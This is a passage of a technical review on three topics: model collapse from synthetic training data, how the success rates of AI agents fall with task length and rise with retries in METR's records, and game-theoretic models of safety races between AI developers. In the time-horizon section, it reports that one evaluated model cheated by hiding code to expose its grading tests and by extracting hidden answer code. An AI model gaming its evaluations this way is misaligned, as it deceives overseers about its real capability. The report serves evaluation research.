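Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, seem to contradict the reassuring result on accumulation. They warn that as little as 1% of synthetic data can cause collapse. Their main result involves no loop. A regression learns once from *n* examples, of which a fraction *p* is synthetic and follows slightly different weights from the real ones. If *c*² measures the mismatch, the error with plenty of data is approximately

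σ²*d*/*n* + *p*²*c*²

The fitted weights end up a fraction *p* of the way from the real weights to the synthetic ones, and the second term is the square of that distance. Adding more data of the same mixture shrinks only the first term, so the error eventually levels off.

The word "collapse" overstates the effect when the synthetic share is small. With 100 weights and σ² and *c*² both equal to 1, a synthetic share of 1% puts the floor at 0.0001, and the first term doesn't fall that low until there are a million examples. With 10,000 examples, that share raises the error by about 1%, while a share of 10% would double the error.

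Synthetic data can also help under this formula. If half of the 10,000 examples are synthetic, discarding them doubles the first term from 0.01 to 0.02, while keeping them adds *c*²/4, so keeping them is better when *c*² is below 0.04.

Dohmatob and colleagues saw the predicted levelling-off in small networks that recognise handwritten digits. They also trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on mixtures of "real" and synthetic children's stories, though the "real" stories were again written by another AI model. Moderate amounts of synthetic text delayed the improvement that comes with more data. The researchers expect a plateau to follow, but the experiment did not reach one.

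This result is compatible with the bound for accumulation because the two use different standards for collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether the error stays bounded as the loop continues, which it does under accumulation. Dohmatob and colleagues ask whether more data keeps reducing the error, as it would if all the data were real. Accumulation fails this second test, since ten accumulated batches in the table above leave an error of 1.55*v*, while ten real batches would reduce it to 0.10*v*.

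### Eight definitions of collapse

Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse. Three concern the average error on real data: a catastrophic increase, any increase compared with training on real data alone, or growth without limit. Four concern the model's output: it loses variance, loses or blurs whole categories, loses rare cases, or includes things that could never occur in the real data. The eighth is a change in the scaling law, which is the harm Dohmatob and colleagues derive.

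Researchers can therefore disagree about whether the same graph shows collapse. Alemohammad and colleagues trained an image generator on a mixture of real faces and a growing stock of synthetic ones. Its error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. They called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same curve as evidence against collapse because the error had stopped rising.

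Schaeffer and colleagues do not expect average error to rise catastrophically or without limit, but they expect models to lose some rare material and think scaling laws may change. They give most weight to studies in which data accumulates, compute grows and data quality improves, as they believe happens at leading developers. Schaeffer was also a lead author of the accumulation study, so the review is not an independent check on it.

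They support their forecast with a calculation for the replacement loop. When a model copies the observed frequencies of a finite list of items, the expected time until only one item remains is proportional to the sample size times the entropy, a measure of how varied the list is. They conclude that with roughly a quadrillion tokens of public text, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse. This addresses the fear that models will become useless, but we can infer little from it about rare items, which can disappear in a single generation at any sample size. The calculation also leaves out systematic errors, which more samples don't reduce.

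### Filters, fixed teachers and the web

Developers select which of the data they find to train on, and this selection can help or hurt. A check that catches false statements or broken code reduces the systematic error *b*. Dohmatob and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet studied rigorously how well filtering prevents collapse. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites a result by Qiao and colleagues that biased selection of samples can speed up collapse.

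Suppose a quality filter in the Gaussian loop removes every output more than two standard deviations from the mean, which is about 5% of them. The remaining outputs have only 77% of the original variance. If each generation's data replace the old data, 10% of the variance remains after nine synthetic generations, even with very large samples. If the new data are added to the old, 64% remains after nine generations and about 38% after 99. Keeping the old data slows the narrowing but doesn't stop it, because the filter biases every generation in the same way.

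Developers produce much synthetic training data deliberately, rather than through an uncontrolled loop. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026) describes a framework for doing this and cites a guide to generating trillions of tokens. If one fixed model generates the data, the errors of students trained on it don't affect that model. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that learn from one another, and concludes that a model can train entirely on synthetic data without collapsing if all its sources are stable. A student still learns the fixed model's mistakes, so the mismatch term in Dohmatob and colleagues' formula describes training on a fixed model's data better than the replacement loop's growing error does.

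The size of the problem for text from the open web depends on how much of it AI systems wrote, which the available figures don't measure. Schaeffer and colleagues cite a February 2024 statement by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which they take to mean that ChatGPT produced about a thousandth as many words per day as humanity. That counts private conversations as well as published text. *Dream machine* (2026), an essay on the creative economy, quotes a figure of 51% for the share of web traffic that comes from bots, but this isn't the share of text that AI wrote. The essay adds that most companies don't disclose how far they filter synthetic material out of their training data. Even a reliable estimate of the AI-written share would supply only *p* in the formula, and the harm also depends on *c*².

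Of these models, accumulation comes closest to how developers assemble data from the web. Developers keep their older collections and usually train each new model from scratch on a larger set. Meta's Llama models, for example, went from 1.4 trillion training tokens in the first version to 15 trillion in the third. Almost no developer uses the replacement loop that produced the most alarming results. But the bound of 1.645 probably doesn't hold in practice either, because filters and shared blind spots cause errors that don't average out.

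The more likely harm is that models learn less from each additional token of web text than they would from human text, and that rare material gradually becomes scarcer. Rare cases barely affect average loss, so it is a poor measure of that scarcity. Developers could test for both problems by training one model on a recent crawl and another on an equal amount of text from before 2022, then comparing them on rare facts, minority languages and unusual styles. If the model trained on older text did better, developers would have reason to keep adding a fixed share of new human writing, which in the regression model limits systematic errors as well as random ones.

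## Long tasks and repeated attempts: independence against benchmark records

AI developers and their customers want systems that can do long tasks, such as writing a whole program or running an experiment from start to finish. An AI agent is a language model that works through such a task by itself, using tools like a terminal or a web browser. Anyone who plans to rely on an agent needs to know how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer, and how much repeated attempts improve its chance of success. If failures are independent, a one-line formula gives each of these. METR has recorded tens of thousands of attempts by agents at tasks of known length, and researchers have used these records to test the formulas.

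### Success over many steps

Suppose a task has *n* steps, the agent gets each one right with probability *p*, the steps are independent, and a single error ruins the task. The chance of success is then *p*^*n*. An agent that gets 99% of steps right completes a 100-step task in 37% of attempts.

Setting *p*^*n* equal to a target success rate *s* and solving for *n* gives the longest task the agent can complete at that rate:

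*n* = ln *s* / ln *p*

If steps succeed independently and a task requires all of them, an agent that gets 99% of steps right has a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing a 693-step task, so making a tenth as many errors lets the agent do tasks about ten times as long.

People have drawn opposite conclusions from this formula. The AI researcher Yann LeCun made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, point out that once the steps are fairly reliable, a small improvement in each step greatly increases the length of the tasks an agent can finish. A benchmark of short questions can therefore make progress look slower than it is.

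The formula also covers agents that correct some of their errors. If an agent immediately notices and repairs nine errors out of ten, the probability that a step ruins the task falls from 0.01 to 0.001, and the 50% horizon rises from 69 steps to 693. Success still falls exponentially with task length, but more slowly, so an exponential decline is not evidence that agents fail to recover from mistakes.

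### A half-life for AI agents

To estimate an AI system's time horizon, METR fits a logistic curve to its success rates. For a task that takes a skilled human a time *t*, the curve is

*S*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon and β determines how steeply success falls around it. The horizon for any other success rate *p* is *h*(1/*p* − 1)^(1/β).

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve with only one parameter. If an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time, its success rate is

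*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*T*₅₀)

where *T*₅₀ is the 50% horizon. This is *p*^*n* with the number of steps proportional to the human time, and *T*₅₀ works like the half-life of a radioactive atom. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. The 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon is 1/69 of it, and the 99.9% horizon is 1/693.

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best system in METR's original 2025 paper, the 50% horizon was 59 minutes and the 80% horizon was 15 minutes. Their ratio, 0.25, was close enough to 0.32 for such noisy data. Ord also drew exponential curves over METR's charts for six agents and judged them to fit about as well as METR's logistic curves. He called the evidence suggestive and asked for a formal comparison.

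The humans METR timed did not fit the model. About half of them succeeded at tasks of an hour and a half, and more than 20% still succeeded at 12 hours. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so a constant hazard predicts a success rate of 0.4%. Ord's article gives 6.25% because it mistakenly halves the success rate, rather than squaring it, each time the task length doubles, so the mismatch is much larger than he realised. Ord suggested that humans may be better at correcting their mistakes, but he noted that the graph combines people of different ability, which could produce the same pattern.

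### Letting the hazard change

The usual next step in survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail, is a Weibull curve, like the one Lee and colleagues used for hardware failures. It adds a shape parameter κ:

*S*(*t*) = 2^(−(*t*/*T*₅₀)^κ)

When κ = 1, this is Ord's model. The hazard falls over time if κ is below 1 and rises if it is above 1. In January 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted this curve to METR's data. He found that κ was below 1 for every AI model he tested, between about 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for humans.

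The table shows how much the shape matters for an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour.

| Shape κ | Success at 15 minutes | At 4 hours | At 8 hours | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant hazard) | 84% | 6% | 0.4% | 52 seconds |
| 0.6 | 74% | 20% | 9% | 3 seconds |
| 0.37 | 66% | 31% | 22% | 0.04 seconds |

An agent with a lower shape parameter does better on long tasks and worse on short ones. The half-life model therefore overstates the length of task that such an agent can complete with 99% reliability.

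In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord gave up the assumption of a constant hazard rate after Hamilton's refit persuaded him. He gave little weight to the better fit alone, because a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. He was convinced because every model's shape parameter was significantly below 1. This agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks, because the agents had all attempted much the same tasks, and any feature of those tasks that lowers the shape parameter would lower it for every agent.

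### Easy tasks mixed with hard ones

Differences between tasks are one such feature. Suppose half the tasks in a benchmark have a constant hazard of 0.1 per hour and the other half a constant hazard of 2 per hour. The average success rate is

*S*(*t*) = ½e^(−0.1*t*) + ½e^(−2*t*)

The 50% horizon is about 1.1 hours. With a single constant hazard and that horizon, the agent would complete under 1% of eight-hour tasks. In this example it completes 22%, and nearly all of the tasks it completes are from the easier half.

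The average hazard falls from 1.05 per hour at the start to 0.10 after four hours because almost all the attempts still running by then are on easier tasks. No individual attempt becomes safer as it goes on. A Weibull curve through the success rates at 1.1 and eight hours would have a shape parameter of 0.39, close to Hamilton's value for humans.

Ord had warned of this effect in a footnote to his 2025 article, noting that a constant hazard could hold for every task without being visible in the average.

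A forecaster can use the average curve to predict the share of eight-hour tasks an agent will complete without knowing the cause, provided the new tasks have the same mixture of easy and hard. The cause does matter for deciding how to improve agents. Ord read Hamilton's results as a sign of an important gap between humans and AI agents, but the curves can't show that humans are better at correcting errors, because a group of people with different abilities would also produce a low shape parameter.

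Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves a general version of this point. If METR's logistic curve has a slope β of 1 or less, a mixture of constant hazards can reproduce it exactly, and so can a mixture of tasks in which the hazard rises as the agent works. More data of the same kind could trace the curve more precisely but could not distinguish between these two explanations.

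### Running the same task twice

Repeated runs do contain the missing information. Suppose each task has its own difficulty *Z*, and a run succeeds with probability exp(−*Zt*^*k*). Here *k* is the shape within a single task, free of the mixing that affects κ. The probability that two independent runs both succeed is the square of this:

exp(−2*Zt*^*k*) = exp(−*Z*(2^(1/*k*)*t*)^*k*)

Two successes at length *t* are therefore exactly as likely as one success at length 2^(1/*k*)*t*. This holds for every *Z*, so it also holds for the average over tasks if long and short tasks have the same spread of difficulty. With a constant hazard, two successes at one-hour tasks are as likely as one success at a two-hour task. The equivalent single task is longer than two hours if the hazard falls and shorter if it rises.

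In the example with two kinds of task, two runs at the same one-hour task both succeed 42% of the time. If all one-hour tasks were equally hard, with the same average success rate of 52%, both would succeed 27% of the time.

METR's records show large differences in success rate between tasks of similar length. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a GPT-5 agent's results on tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and three hours, close to the agent's time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR usually runs each task at least six times. If every task had a 50% chance of success, six independent runs would all succeed or all fail only about 3% of the time.

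Zhao used METR's repeated runs to estimate 1/*k*, which would be above 1 if the hazard fell during a task. No model's 95% interval was entirely above 1 in any of the main analyses. For the five leading models in METR's original dataset, the estimates from runs started at different times were between 0.24 and 0.43, with every interval below 1. By these estimates, two successes at a one-hour task were about as likely as one success at a task of 1.2 to 1.35 hours.

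Taken literally, these estimates mean that the hazard rises as agents work, the opposite of what Ord concluded from the shape of the curve. But an agent that always solves some tasks and never solves others would also have a 1/*k* near zero, whatever happened during its attempts. Zhao accepts that difficulty for an AI agent may simply grow faster than human working time. The result is also less certain on METR's newer dataset, where none of the ten leading models had an interval entirely below 1 when Zhao used only tasks that humans had completed under timed conditions.

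The article is a single-author preprint, and its author reports that AI assistants did much of the mathematical derivation and that he checked it himself. Anyone can verify the central identity from the one line above. The estimates need more caution because they assume that runs are independent given the task, that the logistic curve is right, and that METR didn't repeat runs selectively based on their results. They remove the main reason for believing that the hazard falls, but don't establish that it rises.

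### What agents do after a mistake

To find out what happens within a task, researchers need to observe the same task at several lengths. Sinha and colleagues did this with a deliberately simple exercise that required no outside knowledge or planning. They gave a language model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In every turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

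Nearly all the models they tested got the first turn right almost every time. Even the best of them in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

Accuracy per turn fell as the exercise went on. Sinha and colleagues scored each turn by whether the model had correctly updated its own previous total, so an early mistake did not automatically make later turns wrong. The decline could have come from the growing length of the text the model had to read or from the mistakes in it. To separate these causes, they rewrote the record of the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

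Both causes contributed. With an entirely correct record, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, though the largest models were still nearly perfect. The more errors the record contained, the worse the models did, including the largest. Sinha and colleagues call this "self-conditioning" and suggest that a model trained to continue a text in the most likely way will tend to continue a text full of errors with more errors.

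Errors are therefore not independent for these models, and the hazard rises as a task proceeds. This is compatible with Hamilton's falling curves, because mixing tasks of different difficulty can hide a rising hazard.

The effect disappeared in versions of Qwen3 trained to reason at length before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Removing the history also helped models that don't reason in this way. Since leading agents now generally reason before they act, self-conditioning may matter less for them than for the models in the main experiment.

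In a separate test, Sinha and colleagues asked reasoning models to add up as many numbers as they could in a single turn, with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432. If errors were independent, GPT-5 would have made about one error per 10,000 steps and Sonnet about one per 2,000.

The running-total test is harsher than real work in that its main scoring gives no credit for noticing and correcting a mistake, which programmers do routinely. It is also easier, because every step is alike, while real work involves many kinds of decision. Sinha and colleagues found self-conditioning in more realistic benchmarks too, including one where an agent shops on a website. They caution, however, that success at their exercise is necessary but not sufficient for long real tasks.

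### Trying again

An operator can also let an agent attempt the same task several times and keep a successful result. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Averaging over unequal problems causes an error here too, but in the opposite direction. Suppose a model has a 0.5 chance of solving each problem in one half of a test and a 0.001 chance of solving each in the other half. Its average success rate is 25%. With that average, the formula predicts that the model will solve 94% of the problems in ten attempts. It actually solves 50%, because ten attempts are enough for nearly all the easier problems and hardly any of the others. Reaching 94% would take about 2,200 attempts.

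When difficulty varies, a single success rate underestimates success on long tasks and overestimates success after retries. Attempts that have not yet failed late in a long task are mostly on easy material, and problems still unsolved after many retries are mostly hard.

The effect is large for tasks near an agent's horizon. METR's GPT-5 agent succeeded at about half of such tasks, so the formula with *p* = 0.5 predicts that it would solve 99.9% of them in ten attempts. But if the agent always fails a third of them, it can't solve more than two thirds in ten attempts.

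Researchers had noticed that, in tests with many attempts, the negative logarithm of the average success rate often falls as a power of the number of attempts. This quantity is close to the share of unsolved problems once that share is small. The formula for a single problem implies a much faster, exponential fall. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains how both can be true.

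After *k* attempts, the problems still unsolved are mostly those with a success probability below about 1/*k*. The unsolved share therefore depends on how many very hard problems there are. If the number of problems with success probability *p* is proportional to *p*^(*b*−1) for small *p*, then adding up the failures gives

unsolved share ≈ *C* Γ(*b*) *k*^(−*b*)

where *C* is a constant and Γ is the gamma function. Each problem's chance of remaining unsolved falls exponentially, but new and harder problems keep coming to dominate the remainder, and the total follows a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the power law appears only if the distribution has this form near zero.

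For instance, if success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, *b* is 1 and the unsolved share is exactly 1/(*k* + 1). Ten attempts leave 9% of problems unsolved and a hundred leave 1%. If every problem had a success probability of 0.5, ten attempts would leave only 0.1% unsolved.

They checked the explanation on 128 mathematics problems attempted by Pythia, a family of small open models. Success on each problem improved exponentially, as the formula requires, while the average followed a power law. The single-attempt success rates also had the predicted excess of very small values.

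Schaeffer and colleagues then used the distribution of success rates to predict the exponent *b*, and tested this method by parameter recovery on simulated data. It had about a tenth of the relative error of the usual approach, which fits a straight line to the average results on logarithmic scales. The method did well even when they fitted the wrong type of distribution.

In real data, a model that fails a problem 1,000 times in a row may have a one in 10,000 chance of solving it on each attempt, or no chance at all. Made-up data can leave out this uncertainty. If some problems are impossible for the model, the unsolved share eventually stops falling, and the first 1,000 attempts may not show this. All these results also count a problem as solved if any attempt was correct, but an operator benefits only with a reliable way to recognise the correct attempt, such as a good set of software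 tests.

### Logistic or Weibull

Hamilton compared the Weibull curve with METR's logistic curve on 14 language models. Each curve fitted seven of the models better, and a combined analysis slightly favoured the logistic. In March 2026, METR tested a range of curves by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time and predicting the results on it. The Weibull and most of the logistic versions did about equally well. The best predictions came from a logistic curve with the same slope for every AI model, which suggests there are too few tasks to estimate a separate slope for each model.

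The choice of curve matters more at high reliability. Ord writes that the 99% horizon is a twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under the logistic. Hamilton gives both a tenfold and a hundredfold gap, each labelled 99.9%, so one of the labels must be a mistake.

The formulas for the two curves give smaller gaps. Hamilton found that the fitted curves nearly coincide for success rates between 20% and 80%. If they agree exactly at 20% and 80% and the Weibull shape is 0.6, the Weibull horizon is shorter by a factor of 4 at 99%, 12 at 99.9% and 35 at 99.99%. Hamilton's tenfold gap is therefore about right for 99.9%. Ord's twentyfold gap at 99% would require a Weibull shape of about 0.27, lower than even the human value.

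More seriously, no curve fitted mainly to the middle of the data gives a believable 99% horizon. METR's logistic fit for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. Extending the same curve to 99% gives roughly 20 seconds. A constant hazard with a 12-hour half-life gives 10 minutes for the 99% horizon.

Occasional failures on very short tasks cause much of this. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on such tasks, so a few failures make the fitted curve flatter. METR demonstrated the effect by changing all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. Although this change could only improve the model's record, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours. By the same formula, the 99% horizon would rise from 20 seconds to about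 four minutes.

In a January note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) estimates that measuring 99% horizons would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths. Far fewer than 1% of those tasks would have to be faulty. If 2% of tasks were impossible because of errors in their instructions or scoring, even a perfect agent would score 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

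### Tasks, timings and cheating

Until March 2026, METR's fitting program included a penalty that made all the curves slightly too flat. Removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. METR also found that replacing the logistic curve with reasonable alternatives lowers these 50% horizons by up to 35% and raises the 80% horizons by up to 100%.

The human times also contain errors. METR estimates that 80% of timed human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. When it has no successful human attempt, it estimates the length instead, and 80% of those estimates fall within a factor of four. The longest tasks in the suite are therefore probably shorter than they appear, since tasks with overestimated lengths are more likely to rank among the longest.

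METR estimated how much this inflates the horizons by adding further random errors to the times, refitting the curve, and extrapolating back to zero error. This lowered the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by about a third, to 7 hours 38 minutes. METR treats this figure as a rough guide, because adding the same amount of error again sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it.

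According to METR, the selection of tasks creates more uncertainty than any of these choices. Its confidence intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the tasks and attempts, often extend by a factor of two in both directions. Leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, lowered the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 40%, mainly because the model had done very well on a handful of them.

A revision of the suite in January 2026 had similar effects. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR attributes such changes mostly to the new set of tasks and to chance. The revised suite has 228 tasks. Of these, 31 take a human eight hours or more, but humans had completed only five of them under timed conditions.

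The original suite had even fewer tasks, with just 14 that took between one and four hours, according to *How to game the METR plot*. The leading models' horizons moved through that range during 2025. With so few tasks, an agent that happens to be good at two or three of them can gain a noticeably longer horizon.

The kind of work affects the horizon even more than the particular tasks do. METR reported in its January note that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter when an AI system has to operate a computer by looking at the screen. A horizon measured on software tasks is therefore a poor guide to such work, whatever curve one fits.

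By mid-2026, deciding what counted as success had become harder than choosing a curve. In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

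METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, and left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

The scoring rule thus changed the estimate by a factor of more than 20, whereas the estimates from METR's alternative curves for Opus 4.6 differed by a factor of about 1.5. The usual confidence interval doesn't account for this, since it reflects only the choice of tasks and random variation between runs. The two higher figures are also extrapolations, because no task in the suite takes a human more than 30 hours and METR regards any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable.

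METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

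## Races between developers: formulas, simulated populations and human participants

A company that skips safety tests can release its AI system sooner, and its rivals may then feel they have to skip theirs. A model of competing developers therefore needs game theory, in which each player's payoff depends on what the others choose. Little data exists on how AI companies make such decisions, so researchers have checked their formulas against simulated populations and, more recently, against people playing a simplified race for money.

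### The AI race game

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) describes one such game. Two developers race to complete a project, and in each round each works either safely or unsafely. Safe work costs *c* and proceeds at speed 1, while unsafe work costs nothing and proceeds at a higher speed, *s*. In every round the developers also share a market worth *b* in proportion to their speeds, but with probability *q* the public finds out about a developer's unsafe work, and that developer earns nothing in the round.

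The first developer to finish wins a prize *B*, and developers who finish together share it. A developer that always works unsafely has a probability *p* of a disaster that destroys all its earnings, and one that works unsafely half the time faces half that risk.

A safe developer needs *W* rounds to finish and an unsafe one needs *W*/*s*. In a later summary, *Evolutionary game theory* (2023), Han has the race end at random. After each round, another is needed with probability ω, so the average length is *W* = 1/(1 − ω), or 100 rounds when ω = 0.99.

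The table gives the average payoff per round.

| Developer | Rival | Payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | *B*/(2*W*) + *b*/2 − *c* |
| Safe | Unsafe | (1 − *q*)*b*/(*s* + 1) + *qb* − *c* |
| Unsafe | Safe | (1 − *p*)(*sB*/*W* + (1 − *q*)*sb*/(*s* + 1)) |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | (1 − *p*)(*sB*/(2*W*) + (1 − *q*²)*b*/2) |

A safe developer never wins the prize against an unsafe one, because even a small advantage in speed is enough to finish first.

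### Where safety is better but doesn't spread

When the race is short and the prize is large, *B*/*W* is much larger than *b* and the market terms hardly matter. Two safe developers then earn about *B*/(2*W*) each, and two unsafe ones earn (1 − *p*)*sB*/(2*W*). Safety is better for both if

*p* > 1 − 1/*s*

Whether safety spreads is a separate matter. Suppose half the developers are safe and half are unsafe. A safe developer earns *B*/(2*W*) against a safe rival and almost nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer earns (1 − *p*)*sB*/*W* against a safe rival and half of that against an unsafe one. The safe developers do better on average, and others therefore tend to copy them, if

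*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*)

*B* and *W* cancel out of both conditions, so replacing the random length of the race with its mean does no harm here.

If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work, the outcome depends on the risk of disaster. Below 33%, unsafe work is better for both developers, and it spreads. Above 78%, safe work is better and spreads. Between 33% and 78%, safe work is better for both developers, but unsafe work spreads anyway. Han and colleagues call this range the dilemma zone, and they think short races need regulation only there.

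The next table uses their values for a short race (*W* = 100, *B* = 10,000, *b* = 4, *c* = 1, *s* = 1.5 and *q* = 0.5).

| Risk of disaster | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 51 | 61.2 | 121.0 | 1.8 |
| 60% | 51 | 30.6 | 60.5 | 1.8 |
| 90% | 51 | 7.7 | 15.1 | 1.8 |

At a 60% risk, two unsafe developers earn 30.6 each, when they could have earned 51 each by both being safe. But a developer gains by abandoning safety whatever its rival does, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Above a risk of about 67%, a developer no longer gains by abandoning safety alone, so developers who had all agreed to be safe would have no reason to break the agreement. Unsafe work still spreads at risks up to 78%, because a lone safe developer among unsafe ones does so badly.

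More competitors make the problem worse, because a single unsafe developer is enough to take the prize from all the safe ones, and larger groups are more likely to contain one. With *N* developers, the upper boundary becomes 1 − 1/(*NH*ₙ*s*), where *H*ₙ is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*N*. For five developers it is 94%, while the lower boundary stays at 33%.

In very long races the market matters more than the prize, and the dilemma can reverse. With the same values but a million rounds, two unsafe developers would earn more than two safe ones at any risk below 33%. Yet always working safely has the advantage over always working unsafely, whatever the risk. Han and colleagues conclude that policy should encourage risk-taking in such cases.

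That advice depends heavily on whose losses count. Han and colleagues count a disaster's harm to the developer and also study disasters that hurt a rival, but they leave out everyone outside the race. If each disaster harmed outsiders ten times as much as it harmed the developer, the 33% boundary in the short race would fall to 3%.

The 33% boundary also depends on counting payoffs per round, which rewards a pair of developers for finishing early. Counting this way makes sense if they can start another race immediately. If there is only one race, two unsafe developers share the same prize as two safe ones but run an extra risk of losing it, so mutual safety is better at any level of risk, ignoring the small market terms.

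### What makes the game solvable

Han and colleagues assume that each of 100 developers is equally likely to race against any other, which makes the population "well-mixed". They allow only three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and a conditional strategy that starts safe and then copies the rival's previous move. From time to time a developer compares its payoff with another's and copies the other's strategy with probability

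1/(1 + e^(−β × difference))

where β measures how strongly payoffs influence imitation. With β = 0.1, a developer that earns 10 less than the other copies it 73% of the time.

They also assume that developers try new strategies so rarely that each one either takes over the whole population or dies out before the next appears. With 100 developers and three strategies there are 5,151 possible mixtures, but under this assumption the calculation needs only the chances of moving between the three populations in which every developer uses the same strategy.

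The conditional strategy doesn't change the boundaries in short races. A developer has already fallen behind by the time it sees its rival's first unsafe move, and matching the rival's speed only keeps the gap constant.

### Rivals on a network

Real companies don't all compete equally. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) used an agent-based simulation to test how much this matters. They placed developers on a network where each one raced against and imitated only its neighbours. They dropped the conditional strategy to keep the comparison simple.

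To check the formula, they first simulated 100 developers who all competed with one another, and the results matched its boundaries. They then placed 1,024 developers on a 32 × 32 grid with four neighbours each. The regions barely changed, except that some safe development appeared near the top of the dilemma zone. Giving each developer eight neighbours made little further difference.

Results did change in "scale-free" networks, which have hubs: the 1,000 developers had four links on average, but a few had far more. Cimpeanu and colleagues used ten networks of each type and ran 25 simulations on each. In short races, unsafe work became much less common in the dilemma zone, especially when a developer's rivals also tended to compete with each other. Hubs did not help where the risk was only a little above the lower boundary, so the dilemma zone shrank but did not disappear.

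The payoffs at a 60% risk suggest why hubs can help. A hub takes part in many races, so its total earnings are large and its neighbours tend to copy it. Being copied hurts an unsafe hub, whose earnings from each neighbour fall from 60.5 to 30.6 when that neighbour becomes unsafe. It helps a safe hub, whose earnings from each neighbour rise from 1.8 to 51 when that neighbour becomes safe. Safe hubs are therefore likely to end up richer than unsafe ones and to attract more imitators.

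This explanation also fits the finding that most of the effect disappeared when Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's payoff by its number of rivals. The benefit of hubs therefore depends on developers imitating whoever earns the most in total, even if that developer earns no more per race. It also depends on each hub having many small developers around it. Only a few companies are at the frontier of AI, and they mostly compete with all the others, so the formula for *N* developers in one race probably describes them better than a network of 1,000 developers.

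In long races, hubs encouraged risk-taking. This usually raised the developers' average payoff, but it sometimes spread unsafe work where safety would have been better. Cimpeanu and colleagues also added developers that always work safely, whatever their payoff. In long races, placing one such developer (0.1% of the population) at the largest hub was usually enough to make everybody safe, even where taking risks would have given a higher payoff. In a well-mixed population, making 10% of developers permanently safe had very little effect on the rest.

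### The race with human participants

All these simulated developers are programmed to imitate success. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) let people make the choices instead, in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 completed the experiment, and their main analysis covers 338.

Participants played in pairs, each taking the role of a company. A safe move advanced the company by 1 step and an unsafe one by 1.5. In each round, each player earned 1 unit if both moved safely and 2 if both moved unsafely. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize equally.

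Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, in which they lost everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of a player's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

In this version, a player who is always safe earns 59 units on average over nine rounds against a safe opponent and 5.4 against an unsafe one. A player who is always unsafe earns 121.6 against a safe opponent and 68 against an unsafe one, before any setback. Under the simple theory, safety should therefore spread if the maximum risk is above 66%, a boundary that lies between the 60% and 90% groups.

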